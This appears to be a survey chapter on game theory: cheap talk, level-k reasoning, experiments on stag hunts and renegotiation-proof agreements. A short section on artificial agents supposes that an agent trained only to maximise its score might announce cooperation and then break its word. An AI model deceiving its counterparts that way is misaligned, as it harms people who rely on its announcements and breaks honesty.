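If talk works better between more intelligent agents, this should show up in a model that varies how far players think ahead. Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, study one such model, level-k thinking. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that the other player is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1 and does the same, and so on. Experimental studies mostly find people at levels 1, 2 and 3. There may be no actual level-0 players, but level-1 players assume that they face one, and all the higher levels' reasoning builds on that assumption.

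Without talk, thinking further ahead does not help in the 9/8/7/0 stag hunt. Against a random opponent, hare earns 7.5 on average and stag earns 4.5, so a level-1 player hunts hare. A level-2 player expects this and hunts hare too, as do players at every higher level.

### Two steps of reasoning and a slight preference for honesty

Artemis now announces what she will hunt. Ellingsen and Östling assume that players send whichever message earns them more, and tell the truth when the message makes no difference to them. A level-0 speaker does not understand the game, so she has no reason to prefer either message and tells the truth.

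If Artemis is at level 1, she thinks Calliope will ignore the announcement and choose at random. Hunting hare is then Artemis's better choice, and she says "hare" because she has nothing to gain by hiding it. If Calliope is at level 1, she assumes Artemis is a truthful level-0 speaker and hunts whatever Artemis announces.

If Artemis is at level 2, she expects Calliope to follow the announcement. She would get 9 by saying "stag" and hunting stag, 8 by saying "stag" and hunting hare, and 7 by saying "hare" and hunting hare, so she says "stag" and hunts stag. If Calliope is at level 2, she expects to hear "hare". When she hears "stag" instead, she concludes that the speaker must be at level 0 and therefore truthful, so she hunts stag.

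Players at higher levels do the same as level-2 players, so two hunters at level 2 or above always hunt stag together. Talk fails to bring about a stag hunt when the speaker is at level 1, because she announces hare and hunts it, and her listener then hunts hare too. A level-1 listener does no harm, since she believes what she hears.

In two-way talk, both hunters announce at once. A level-1 player plans to do whatever the other announces, so she does not yet know what she will do and picks her own message at random. A level-2 player expects the other to follow her, so she says "stag" and hunts stag whatever she hears. Two-way talk therefore leads a level-1 player to hunt stag whenever she meets a higher-level player, but two level-1 players choose different actions half the time. In a population of players at levels 1 to 3, two-way talk gives a higher average payoff than one-way talk if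 fewer than two thirds of the players are at level 1.

All of this depends on players preferring honesty. Ellingsen and Östling find that without this preference, players at every level behave exactly as they would if they could not talk. The preference can be as weak as you like, since it only breaks ties. A level-2 speaker does not need it, because a payoff of 9 is better than 8. But level-2 speakers rely on level-1 listeners believing them, and those listeners do so only because they assume the speaker is a truthful level-0 player.

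Calliope at level 2 is also right to trust "stag", but for the wrong reason. She thinks Artemis doesn't understand the game, when Artemis has worked out that Calliope will trust her. Crawford (2017), in *Let's talk it over*, applies level-k thinking to the couple who prefer different evenings out, and concludes that such players' agreements "do not reflect a full meeting of the minds".

Ellingsen and Östling think that people listen to announcements partly because they doubt each other's rationality. Suppose Artemis can take a safe 10 or try for 11, but she gets nothing if she tries and Calliope makes a choice that is also bad for Calliope. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people in Artemis's position to take the 10, and some of them to change their minds if Calliope says what she will do. If Artemis were certain that Calliope was rational, she would try for 11 without hearing from her,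 so talk would be useless in this game between two agents who were sure of each other's rationality.

Talk can also reduce the reasoning players need. In a game by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, the only pure-strategy equilibrium gives both players 5, their best possible payoff, but both lose 50 in some other outcomes. Level-k players need five steps of reasoning to find the equilibrium without talk, but only two with it. Ellingsen and Östling prove that, with talk, two steps are enough in every two-player game where one equilibrium is better for both players than any other outcome.

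### When players allow for less sophisticated opponents

In this model, a level-3 player is certain that the other player is at level 2, which is a strange assumption. In Appendix 3, Ellingsen and Östling switch to the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players think the other player could be at any level below their own. The share of players at each level depends on τ, the average level in the population. When τ is 1, a level-3 player thinks the other player has a 40 per cent chance of being at level 0, 40 per cent at level 1 and 20 per cent at level 2.

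Suppose Artemis is at level 3 and τ is 1. She thinks Calliope will follow her announcement with probability 0.6 and otherwise choose at random. If she says "stag" and keeps her word, she averages 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.2. Hunting hare instead averages 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.8, so she lies. A level-2 speaker does the same, because she thinks an even larger share of listeners choose at random.

Suppose Calliope is at level 3 and hears "stag". Half of the level-0 speakers say "stag" and mean it. Level-1 speakers say "hare". All level-2 speakers say "stag" but hunt hare. The two groups who say "stag" are equally common, so Calliope is only 50 per cent sure that Artemis means it. She would need to be 87.5 per cent sure to hunt stag, so she hunts hare.

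This is the behaviour that Aumann described. In the appendix, all players from level 3 up behave this way when τ is between 0.547 and 1.646. (The lower figure seems to include level-1 speakers among those who say "stag". Without them it would be about 0.38.) When τ is between 1.646 and 3, a level-3 speaker announces stag and hunts it, but a level-3 listener still hunts hare, so the speaker gets nothing. When τ is above 3, everyone from level 2 up is honest and trusting again.

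Two-way talk avoids the problem. With Aumann's payoffs, players at level 2 and above always hunt stag together if both make announcements. When τ is below 7, they say "stag" and then hunt whichever animal the other announces, and when τ is higher, they hunt stag regardless of the other's announcement.

### Games in which talk does harm

Talk lowers average payoffs in some versions of Chicken. Suppose each driver gets 2.5 if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. A level-1 driver swerves, because against an opponent who chooses at random, swerving earns 1.75 on average and daring earns 1.5. A level-2 driver therefore dares, and a level-3 driver swerves. Without talk, two drivers at levels 1 or 3 both swerve and get 2.5 each. With one-way talk, one driver always dares while the other swerves, for an average of 2. Ellingsen and Östling calculate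 that drivers do worse on average with one-way talk than without it if fewer than a third of them are at level 2 and the rest are at levels 1 and 3.

Players can even gain from misunderstanding each other. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) shows this with a game of Chicken. Each driver gets 4 if both swerve, while a driver who goes straight when the other swerves gets 5 and leaves the other with 2. If they understand each other perfectly, their best equal outcome averages 3.5 each, which they get by using their messages as a coin toss to decide who goes straight. But if each driver has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other's message, and swerves when she doesn't, each averages about 3.67. The winner of the toss sometimes doesn't realise she has won, so both swerve. The loser swerves either way, so they never crash.

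In other games, speakers have a reason to lie. In one of Ellingsen and Östling's examples, two players who cannot talk both choose the same good action and get 4 each. If one of them can speak, she could get 5 by falsely announcing a third action, which tricks the listener into choosing a different one. Speakers at level 2 tell this lie, and listeners at levels 1 and 2 believe it. Listeners at level 3 don't believe it, and speakers at level 4 don't lie.

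Ellingsen and Östling then enlarge the game by adding more sets of actions that offer the same kind of temptation. With *Q* sets, players who can talk need 2*Q* + 2 steps of reasoning before they are sure to coordinate, or 22 steps with ten sets. Players who can't talk need just one step, so deeper reasoning helps here only by undoing the damage done by talking.

### Unlimited reasoning and a shared language

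In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) puts no limit on how far players reason and asks what a shared language adds. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Lo removes all such strategies, then any that become weakly dominated as a result, and repeats this until none remain.

Calliope could respond to Artemis's announcement in four ways. She could always hunt stag, always hunt hare, hunt what Artemis says she will hunt, or hunt the opposite. Lo's assumption about language rules out only the last, so Calliope may ignore Artemis but never takes "stag" to mean "hare". Lo works through an investment game with the same structure as the stag hunt, but the argument below uses the hunters' payoffs.

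Suppose that Artemis sends a message before the hunt. It matters only if Calliope will follow it. In that case, if Artemis intends to hunt stag, saying "stag" earns her 9 and saying "hare" earns her nothing. If she intends to hunt hare, saying "stag" earns her 8 and saying "hare" earns her 7. Saying "hare" is therefore weakly dominated whatever she intends to do. After one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, Artemis always says "stag", so Calliope learns nothing from the message. Calliope may hunt stag if she is optimistic or hare if she is not. Neither choice is weakly dominated, so the process stops. Both actions survive for both hunters, and one hunter may end up hunting stag alone.

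Lo proves that this happens whenever every announcement is self-committing but the speaker's preferences about what the listener does don't depend on what she plans to do herself. In the case of the couple choosing an evening out, however, a speaker who is going to the club wants company there, so the false announcement is weakly dominated for her. Announcements are truthful after one round of removal, the listener believes them after two, and after three the speaker always names the outing she prefers. One-way talk therefore guarantees coordination for the couple, who want different things, but not for the hunters, who both want the stag. It would also guarantee coordination for the hunters if a hare hunter got 6 instead of 8 when the other hunted stag.

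Lo (2020) points out that a shared language alone does not rule out any equilibrium outcome of the original game. Bad outcomes disappear only when the speaker's incentives give the listener a reason to believe her.

The preference for honesty that makes announcements credible in Ellingsen and Östling's model would not do so in Lo's stag hunt, because it only breaks ties. Lo's speaker always allows some chance that Calliope will follow the announcement, so a speaker who intends to hunt hare does strictly better by saying "stag". A stronger dislike of lying could change what she says.

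Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020), in *Coordination via Delay*, also remove weakly dominated strategies, but their players can reach a definite answer because they can wait. A player who passes up the chance to take the safe action immediately signals that she intends to choose the better one later. If players also help each other whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff, the only outcome that survives is for everyone to wait and then choose the better action if everyone else has waited too. The signal is something a player does, and a player who only wanted the safe payoff could have taken it already.

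### A conversation without end

In Jamison's model of unlimited talk, the players begin with a shared forecast of what each will do, which might come from custom. In every round, each player announces an action. A player's first announcement is credible if the action is self-committing. A later announcement is credible only if the action is the best reply, or very nearly, to either the current forecast of the other player's action or the average of the other player's credible announcements so far. Credible announcements gradually shift the forecast, and the players ignore all others. Either player can also erase her own record and start again.

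Suppose the conversation settles down, so that each player's average approaches a limit. Jamison assumes the players then believe these averages. Each is still making credible announcements, so what she announces must be a best reply to what the other has settled on. The two limits are therefore best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium, and any Nash equilibrium of the game can arise this way. For example, if the forecast points strongly to hare and both hunters keep announcing hare, they end up hunting hare.

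Jamison also assumes that players use the talking stage optimally, which means that nobody talks in a weakly dominated way. Suppose the conversation is heading towards hare. Artemis can wipe out her record and announce stag. If Calliope does the same, both can go on announcing stag, which is now credible because it is the best reply to the other's new record, and eventually they both expect stag. If Calliope doesn't join in, Artemis can return to announcing hare and has lost nothing, because nobody hunts until the conversation is over. Trying for the stag is sometimes better than not trying and never worse, so both hunters try, and with unlimited time they eventually try together.

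Jamison's hunters cannot get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, because they do not know in advance that anyone will ignore them. Jamison answers Aumann that rational players know they will end up in some equilibrium, so a speaker cannot hope to fool anyone. This is true within the model, because after a long enough run of "stag", each hunter is sure that the other will hunt stag, and hunting hare would then earn 8 instead of 9. But the hunters are sure only because Jamison assumes that they believe the averages. A hunter who secretly planned to hunt hare could also say "stag" a thousand times, and in the model Calliope cannot worry about that. Jamison acknowledges that players must put a little faith in credible announcements, and does not prove that every conversation settles down.

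### The secret handshake

Messages can also acquire meaning by natural selection, without anyone reasoning about them. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs and always hunt hare, a few newcomers might give a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who gives the signal and hare with everyone else. They get 7 against the old population, like everybody else, but 9 with each other, so their numbers grow until the whole population hunts stag. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, calls this a secret handshake and uses it to show that newcomers can displace any stable outcome that has a lower payoff than another.

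The handshake works only if few hare hunters use it. Suppose a share *n* of the population are newcomers and a share *f* are imitators, who give the signal but hunt hare. The newcomers average 7 + 2*n* − 7*f* and the imitators average 7 + *n*. The newcomers do better only if they outnumber the imitators by more than seven to one, which is the same 7/8 threshold Calliope faces. This holds whether the imitators mean to deceive anyone or just happen to use the signal.

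In the stag hunt, imitators cannot catch up if the newcomers are well ahead, because an imitator gets 8 against a newcomer while another newcomer gets 9. A handshake does not protect cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Imitators who give the signal and then defect always do better than newcomers, because they get 3 rather than 2 against a newcomer and 1 rather than 0 against an imitator.

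Two later papers deal with populations in which every signal is already in use. Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-play Communication* (1995), let players drift between strategies that do equally well. If nobody pays attention to messages, one may fall out of use by chance and become available for a handshake. Kim and Sobel found that only the efficient outcome is stable when players have no conflict of interest, but that many outcomes can be stable when their interests conflict.

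In *Language, Meaning and Games* (2008), Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull give messages a fixed meaning and introduce the tie-breaking preference for honesty that Ellingsen and Östling later adopted. Hare hunters who expect their messages to be ignored then say "hare", which leaves "stag" free for newcomers to use, and selection again favours the efficient outcome. Ellingsen and Östling think these evolutionary models are better suited to games that a population has played many times than to a first meeting in an unfamiliar game.

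### Reasoning, honesty and convention

In these models, deeper reasoning alone does little to make announcements credible. Level-k players without a preference for honesty hunt hare at every level, and Lo's players may hunt hare however far they reason, even though they share a language. A shared language seems to help more when speakers have private information to report. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, require players to use messages in a commonly understood order, and find that under a standard condition only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

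The stag hunters succeed when someone has a reason to believe an announcement. Ellingsen and Östling's reason is that simple players are honest, while Jamison assumes the belief directly. Once the listener is likely enough to believe the announcement, a second step of reasoning lets the speaker see that she can safely announce stag and hunt it.

How deeply players think others reason can matter more than how deeply they reason themselves. In the cognitive hierarchy model with one-way talk, when τ (the average level of reasoning in the population) is 1, Artemis says "stag" but hunts hare whether she is at level 2 or level 10, because she thinks too many listeners choose at random. Raising τ to 4 makes her keep her word even at level 2.

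## What people do after announcing that they will cooperate

How much Calliope should trust someone who says "stag" depends on how often people who say it then hunt stag. Economists have measured this by paying volunteers to play stag hunts for points, usually with a new or randomly chosen partner each round so that nobody can build a reputation. The volunteers see neutral labels such as 1 and 2, but the payoffs make one choice stag and the other hare.

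### When a hare hunter gains by lying

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's objection on 160 people, using two versions of the game. In both, the players got 1,000 points each if they hunted stag together, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the first version, a hare hunter got 800 points whatever the other player did, and so had no motive to lie. In the second, a hare hunter got 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 otherwise. Half of the participants chose without communicating. The other half first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", then saw the other player's answer before choosing.

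| | Hare always pays 800 | Hare pays 900 or 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| One hunted stag alone, without talk | 30% | 27% |
| One hunted stag alone, with talk | 13.5% | 47% |
| Share of announcements that were "stag" | 85.5% | 81% |
| Share who hunted stag after both announced it | 96% | just under 50% |

People announced stag about equally often in the two versions, so the difference came from what they did next. When both players had announced stag, both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in the first version, but only 32 times out of 130 in the second. Of the people who said "stag" and then hunted hare, 75 per cent in the first version were reacting to a partner who had said "hare", compared with 26 per cent in the second, where most broke their word to someone who had also said "stag".

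These outcomes imply that talk raised average earnings in the first version from about 684 points a round to 886. In the second version it slightly lowered them, from about 649 to 638, because many more people hunted stag alone. Distrust made sense in that version, because someone who had both said and heard "stag" faced roughly even odds that the partner would hunt stag. At those odds, hunting stag earned about 500 points on average and hunting hare about 800.

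Talk raised the share of people hunting stag in the second version from 19 to 42 per cent, although Aumann's argument implies that it should have had no effect. He was closer to the truth about agreements, which people broke more often than they kept. The second version is also slightly riskier, which complicates the comparison with the first. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if a player is at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other will do the same, compared with 80 per cent in the first version. Without talk, though, people behaved much the same in both.

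Clark and colleagues then tried a third version, in which a hare hunter got 900 if both hunted hare and only 700 if the other hunted stag, so players who planned to hunt hare now wanted their partners to know it. When both players announced stag, both hunted it 18 times out of 25. But only about half of all announcements were for stag, and play settled on hare. Players could already get 900 by both hunting hare, so they had little to gain by proposing something riskier. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how people responded, announcing hare was the better choice unless hunting hare together paid less than about 850. Announcements can be believable and still leave people in the worse equilibrium, because people may use them to agree on it.

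### One speaker or two

Charness got very different results in Barcelona, where only one player in each pair made an announcement, in writing. If both players hunted stag, each got 90. A hare hunter got 80 if the other player hunted stag and 70 otherwise, so a hare hunter could gain by lying. Yet 95 per cent of the announcements were "stag", and 94 per cent of the people who made them did hunt stag. Their listeners were just as likely to do so. Both players hunted stag after 282 of the 315 announcements, or 89.5 per cent. When players could not communicate, both hunted stag only 16 per cent of the time.

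Charness also varied the risk by paying a lone stag hunter 50, 10 or 0. Depending on that payoff, a player needed to be 67 to 87.5 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag before doing the same. Both players hunted stag in 84 to 88 per cent of pairs, whatever the payoff. This suggests that the slightly higher risk in the second Manchester game was not the main reason talk failed there.

Charness reran both of the main Manchester games with a single speaker. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had studied the first game in 1992, with one speaker and with two. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both players hunted stag. The 1992 figures come from the last 11 of 22 rounds.

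| | No talk | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare always pays 800** | 0 (Cooper), 2 (Clark) | 53 (Cooper), 72 (Charness) | 90 (Cooper), 70 (Clark) |
| **Hare pays 900 or 700** | 5.5 (Clark) | 84 (Charness) | 18.5 (Clark) |

In the game where lying can pay, one speaker succeeded far more often than two. In the other game, two speakers did better in the 1992 experiment, but the later studies found little difference. The one-speaker figures in the top row are lower partly because people who wanted the safe payoff were willing to say so. With the top row's payoffs, 20 of Charness's 120 senders announced hare, but none did when hare paid 900 or 700.

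The Barcelona and Manchester experiments differed in more than the number of speakers. Charness's participants wrote on paper, while those in Manchester used computers, and the two groups may have had different expectations about strangers. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) avoided this problem by running every condition on the same online platform, with 136 participants in the United States. In the version with equal payoffs, pairs hunted stag together 20 per cent of the time without talk, 90 per cent with one speaker and 51 per cent with two. These figures cover the last five of 15 rounds, and each condition had only about 20 participants, so they are rough.

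Adding a second speaker did harm in Agranov's experiment because pairs often failed to agree, whereas Clark's pairs in Manchester mostly agreed and then broke the agreement. Agranov's single speakers proposed stag 92 per cent of the time, and both players almost always followed the proposal. With two speakers, both proposed stag only 62 per cent of the time, and people hunted stag only when both had proposed it.

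Ellingsen and Östling's models of limited reasoning fit these results poorly. With Aumann's payoffs, they predict that players will succeed when both speak, but that a lone speaker may lie. The opposite happened in Manchester and Barcelona. The economist Quazi Shahriar tried a version of the model in which lying reduces a player's utility and players sometimes make mistakes. This version explained his experimental data better, according to Chapman University's announcement of the lecture *When Does Cheap Talk Fail to Increase Efficient Coordination* (2012). Talk helped in some of his coordination games and did harm in others, depending on which equilibria were payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

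A more recent experiment is too small to settle much. Guerci (2026), in *GT Behaviour*, had 16 pairs play a stag hunt before and after exchanging announcements. Hare always paid 14 and hunting stag together paid each player 20, so nobody had a motive to lie. The number of pairs that hunted stag together was eight both before and after the exchange. Four more pairs ended up coordinating, but on hare. Of the 32 participants, 25 did what they had announced.

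### Choosing before speaking

Farrell accepted Aumann's criticism for speakers who have already decided what to do. Charness tested this by having senders fill in their decision sheets before they received a message form, and listeners knew this. In his game, where a lone stag hunter gets 10, both players hunted stag 88 per cent of the time when the message came first, 38 per cent when the choice came first, and 13 per cent without messages.

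Senders still announced stag 82 per cent of the time, but had chosen it in only 57 per cent of those cases. The results varied widely across Charness's six groups of six participants. In one group, every choice that followed an announcement of stag was stag, while in another only 3 out of 46 were. Two groups chose stag almost throughout, two quickly settled on hare and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

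One would expect this split if trust and distrust can both sustain themselves. The order in which people speak and choose seems to affect which pattern a group falls into, though six groups are too few to say how often.

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to check whether his participants had kept their word simply because they had put it in writing. Mutual cooperation gave each player 90 points and mutual defection 70, while a lone defector got 120 and the cooperator 10. Of 90 senders, 71 announced that they would cooperate, and only 7 of them did. Few of the listeners believed them. Writing down a promise therefore did little to make people keep it when they could gain at least 30 points by breaking it. This fits Farrell's distinction between self-committing announcements, such as "I will hunt stag", and those that are not, such as "I will cooperate".

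### Giving reasons

Crawford objected that Aumann's hunters can only choose from a fixed list of messages, whereas real people can explain themselves. In the stag hunts that Dugar and Shahriar (2018) ran for *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, players who could only announce an intention did no better than players who could not talk. When players could write anything, most gave a reason for choosing the efficient action, and coordination improved. A fixed list worked as well as free writing once it included a message that gave a reason, so the benefit seems to have come from the reason.

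It is harder to explain why giving a reason makes the announcement more believable, since someone who planned to hunt hare could give one too. The listener may take the reason as evidence that the speaker understands the game, or people may find it harder to lie once they have argued for something.

Charness, Feri and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, build the second idea into a model in which people mind telling a lie in their own words more than choosing one from a menu. They tested it on 432 people in Cologne. Most played in groups of eight, in which each person could exchange messages with four others for 90 seconds before playing a game with one of the four, chosen at random. The game was Aumann's stag hunt, with the payoffs multiplied by ten and a third action added. Two players who both chose the third action got 100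 each, more than the 90 each they got if both chose stag. But a player who expected the other to choose it could get 110 by choosing stag or hare instead, which left the other with nothing.

Without messages, people chose the third action about 9 per cent of the time. When they could send only a letter naming an action, they chose it 13 per cent of the time in one arrangement of the groups and 15 per cent in the other. With free chat, they chose it 92.5 and 99 per cent of the time. Only about a quarter of the people whose last letter named the third action went on to choose it, while nearly everyone who proposed it in a chat did. In the early rounds, 44 per cent of chat messages appealed to what everyone would gain, but later most were friendly conversation.

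These people kept promises that were not self-committing, while the players in Charness's prisoner's dilemma did not. Free chat may explain much of the difference, but breaking a promise also gained only 10 points in Cologne. Partners also came from the same 16 participants for 40 rounds, so people may have cared how the others would behave later. Cooperation dipped slightly in the last few rounds, which fits that explanation.

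Charness and colleagues also removed the third action, which left exactly Aumann's game. People then hunted stag a little over 10 per cent of the time without messages and 75 per cent of the time with letters alone. In Manchester, where both players also chose their messages from a fixed menu and could gain by lying, only 42 per cent of choices were stag. Unlike players in Manchester, people in Cologne could watch what others were announcing and change their own letters until the 90 seconds ran out. Clark and colleagues had suggested that several stages of announcements might work better than one. This could explain why two-way talk has given such varied results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

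The content of messages matters in other experiments too. Buyukboyaci and Kucuksenel (2016) found in *Coordination and Cheap Talk* that direct messages increased coordination on the better equilibrium of a stag hunt but indirect ones did not, possibly because people interpreted the indirect ones differently. Agranov's survey *Communication in Games* describes a 2019 experiment by Wang and Houser in which players had no conflict of interest. Free-form messages helped these players coordinate by conveying the sender's attitude as well as the intended action. A fixed menu of messages that covered both worked equally well.

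Fixed menus of messages may also encourage dishonesty. In experiments where one player has private information and advises another, the adviser tends to exaggerate. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, suggests that the limited choice of messages may be part of the reason.

### Messages that people could have paid for

In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016), 250 participants in Pittsburgh played 40 rounds of the stag hunt in which hare always pays 800 and stag pays each player 1,000 if both choose it. In some sessions, players could not send messages. In the others, messages were optional and, depending on the session, were free or cost 10, 100 or 300 points.

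| Price of a message | How often people sent "stag" | How often people hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% |

Even a small charge stopped most people from sending messages, but they still hunted stag nearly as often as when messages were free. They did this from the first round, so they had not learned it from experience.

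Blume and colleagues explain this with forward induction, in which players infer what someone plans to do by assuming that their earlier move was rational. Suppose everyone stays silent and hunts hare, for 800 points. If Artemis pays 100 points to say "stag", Calliope can infer that she means it, because hunting hare after paying would leave her with only 700. Calliope should then hunt stag, and Artemis gets 900. Silent hare hunting is therefore unstable, since either player could gain by paying to send a message. If everyone silently hunts stag, nobody has a reason to pay. People who see this can hunt stag without sending a message. At 300 points, a message costs more than the 200 points it could gain, so the reasoning no longer applies, and most people hunted hare.

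The comparison without messages rests on only three sessions, and in one of them people settled on stag anyway. Hare hunters also had no motive to lie in this game. In Aumann's 9/8/7/0 game, a hare hunter could gain up to one point by deceiving the other player, while two hunters who switched from hare to stag would gain two points each. The same reasoning would therefore work there if sending a message reduced the sender's payoff by between one and two points. If the reduction were smaller, a hare hunter might still send a false message.

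### When the players do not gain equally

In the second half of Agranov's experiment, the total payoff in each equilibrium was the same as before, but only one player gained by moving from hare to stag. Pairs hunted stag together 2 per cent of the time without talk, 27 per cent with one speaker and 28 per cent with two.

Most people still did what the message proposed, and with one speaker, both players did so at least 80 per cent of the time. But fewer than half of the speakers proposed stag, 48 per cent when the speaker was the player with nothing to gain and 38 per cent when it was the player who stood to benefit. Agranov concludes that people took the inequality into account before they spoke.

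Both-hare is not strictly a bad equilibrium here, because one player does not prefer both-stag to both-hare. The result therefore does not show that talk fails whenever gains are unequal. Agranov suggests testing a version in which one player gains a little and the other gains a lot, which would be closer to most real negotiations.

Talk helps to varying degrees in games where each player prefers a different equilibrium. Agranov's survey reports a 1989 experiment by Cooper and his colleagues on a game in which a couple want to go out together but prefer different outings. Pairs coordinated 48 per cent of the time without talk, 55 per cent when both players spoke, and 95 per cent when only one did. Two players who speak at once may name different outings, which can't happen when only one of them speaks and names her favourite.

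This advantage largely disappears in Chicken, where a driver wants the other to swerve no matter what she plans to do herself. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich found in 2002 that letting one player speak raised coordination only from 48 to 53 per cent.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Some of these findings depend more on the rules of the conversation than on human psychology. Two agents, human or not, can announce incompatible plans if they speak at the same time, and letting them revise their announcements gives them a chance to fix this. The argument for charging for messages assumes only that each agent knows the payoffs and expects the other to respond to them. Developers could build revisable announcements or message fees into a system for agents.

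Artificial agents may not keep their word as often as people do. Charness's senders were honest 94 per cent of the time in a game where lying could have benefited them, and their listeners expected this. People may dislike lying, or may have learned to trust strangers in other situations. An agent trained only to maximise its score might have neither reason to be honest, while one trained to be honest might be more reliable than these volunteers. A listener would also have reason to be more careful with an agent that chooses its action before writing its message, as some of Charness's senders did by filling in their decision sheets first.

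When a person plays with a machine, trust also depends on how the machine behaves. People often cooperate less with machines than with other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played prisoner's dilemmas with people or with agents based on large language models, with a new partner each round. Agents that acted fairly overcame this reluctance, but those that acted selfishly or altruistically did not.

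*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied conversations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Promises appeared in 63 to 68 per cent of the contributions when a person talked with an AI, and in 45 per cent when two people talked. Speakers in the human–AI pairs often said they would cooperate if the other player did, but nobody in the human pairs said this. They carried out these conditional plans about 90 to 98 per cent of the time. But a player who broke a promise could lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the same players would keep their word in a single stag hunt.

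## Whether renegotiation-proof agreements are themselves stable

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares an agreement only with its own continuations, so players can still prefer a different agreement to one that passes. For example, always defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is weakly renegotiation-proof, but if one player thinks of the penance plan, both will want to adopt it.

Farrell and Maskin therefore defined a stricter test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, always defecting fails because the penance plan is better for both players. The penance plan passes because, in each of its continuations, no alternative would make both players better off.

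The strong test matters more in the Cournot duopoly, where the firms can earn at most 1 between them and the weak test requires each to get more than 1/9. If a firm punishes a cheater by flooding the market, it lowers their joint profit, so the firms can find another agreement that both prefer. To rule that out, the punisher has to produce 1 unit and earn the whole profit while the cheater produces nothing. But the cheater can earn 1/4 by producing half a unit instead, so this punishment deters only a firm that earns more than 1/4 under the agreement. The strong test therefore rules out agreements that give a firm between 1/9 and 1/4, which the weak test allows.

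### A market in which every agreement can be undercut

When firms compete on price, no agreement passes the strong test. Under the weak test, each firm must get at least about 0.318 of the full profit, so neither can have more than about 0.682. During a punishment, the firms together earn less than the full profit because some of the random prices the punisher has to use are too low.

Suppose a punishment leaves the cheater expecting 0.3 and the punisher 0.6. Both would do better under an agreement that passes the weak test and gives them 0.35 and 0.65. Such a split almost always exists, because the punishment leaves some profit unclaimed and neither firm is getting more than the weak test allows. But the new agreement also relies on random punishments, so the firms would have the same reason to abandon it after the next act of cheating. Farrell and Maskin conclude that sufficiently patient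 firms have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

Farrell and Maskin suspect that their test is too strict. It lets any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement, even one the players would later abandon, disqualify another. The firms might reasonably turn down the 0.35 and 0.65 split because they don't expect it to last.

### Which proposals players should believe

Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray based a definition on this reply in 1989. It applies to sets of agreements that pass the weak test internally. A set is "consistent" if, for every set that challenges it, it either contains an agreement that both players prefer to one in the challenger, or is linked to the challenger by a chain of sets, each containing an agreement that both players prefer to one in the next. At least one consistent set always exists. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this would reassure players who could both gain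 by switching, especially if the challenger is also consistent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that only cyclical behaviour is consistent for some intermediate discount factors.

Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, lets players keep punishments that hurt both of them but restricts what they can credibly propose. Suppose two firms have agreed to share a market and to fight a three-month price war if either cheats. One cheats, then proposes that they skip the war and restart the agreement. But the restarted agreement also requires a price war after cheating, which they would want to skip too. Pearce holds that players will not renegotiate to an agreement whose punishments they would want to skip in the same way. Farrell and Maskin report that under his definition the loss from renegotiation vanishes as players become very patient.

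In symmetric games, players could also judge a proposal by how little it gives the worst-off player. In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989) assume that the players have equal bargaining power. A player can then object to a continuation that gives them less than the lowest payoff anyone could ever receive under some other self-enforcing agreement.

This can reverse Farrell and Maskin's conclusion. Suppose Artemis has cheated in the prisoner's dilemma and δ is 1/2. She now expects 0.5 under the penance plan, but she can point to another plan, in which both players defect for one round after any cheating and then cooperate again. A player who cheats under that plan gets 3, then 0, then 2 in every later round, which averages 2, no better than cooperating throughout. Each player expects 1 during the punishment and never expects less, so Artemis has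 a credible objection to the penance plan. Farrell and Maskin would reject her alternative because both players would rather skip the round of defection. In the 1993 version of the paper, the three economists show that, under modest assumptions, only agreements that treat the players alike after every history survive in infinitely repeated games where everyone can see what has happened.

Cheating may also change what a player can credibly promise. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Rabin assumes that other players will distrust someone who cheated early in the game. In some games, this assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, presumably because the victim has a reason to turn down a fresh start. In other games, it rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players.

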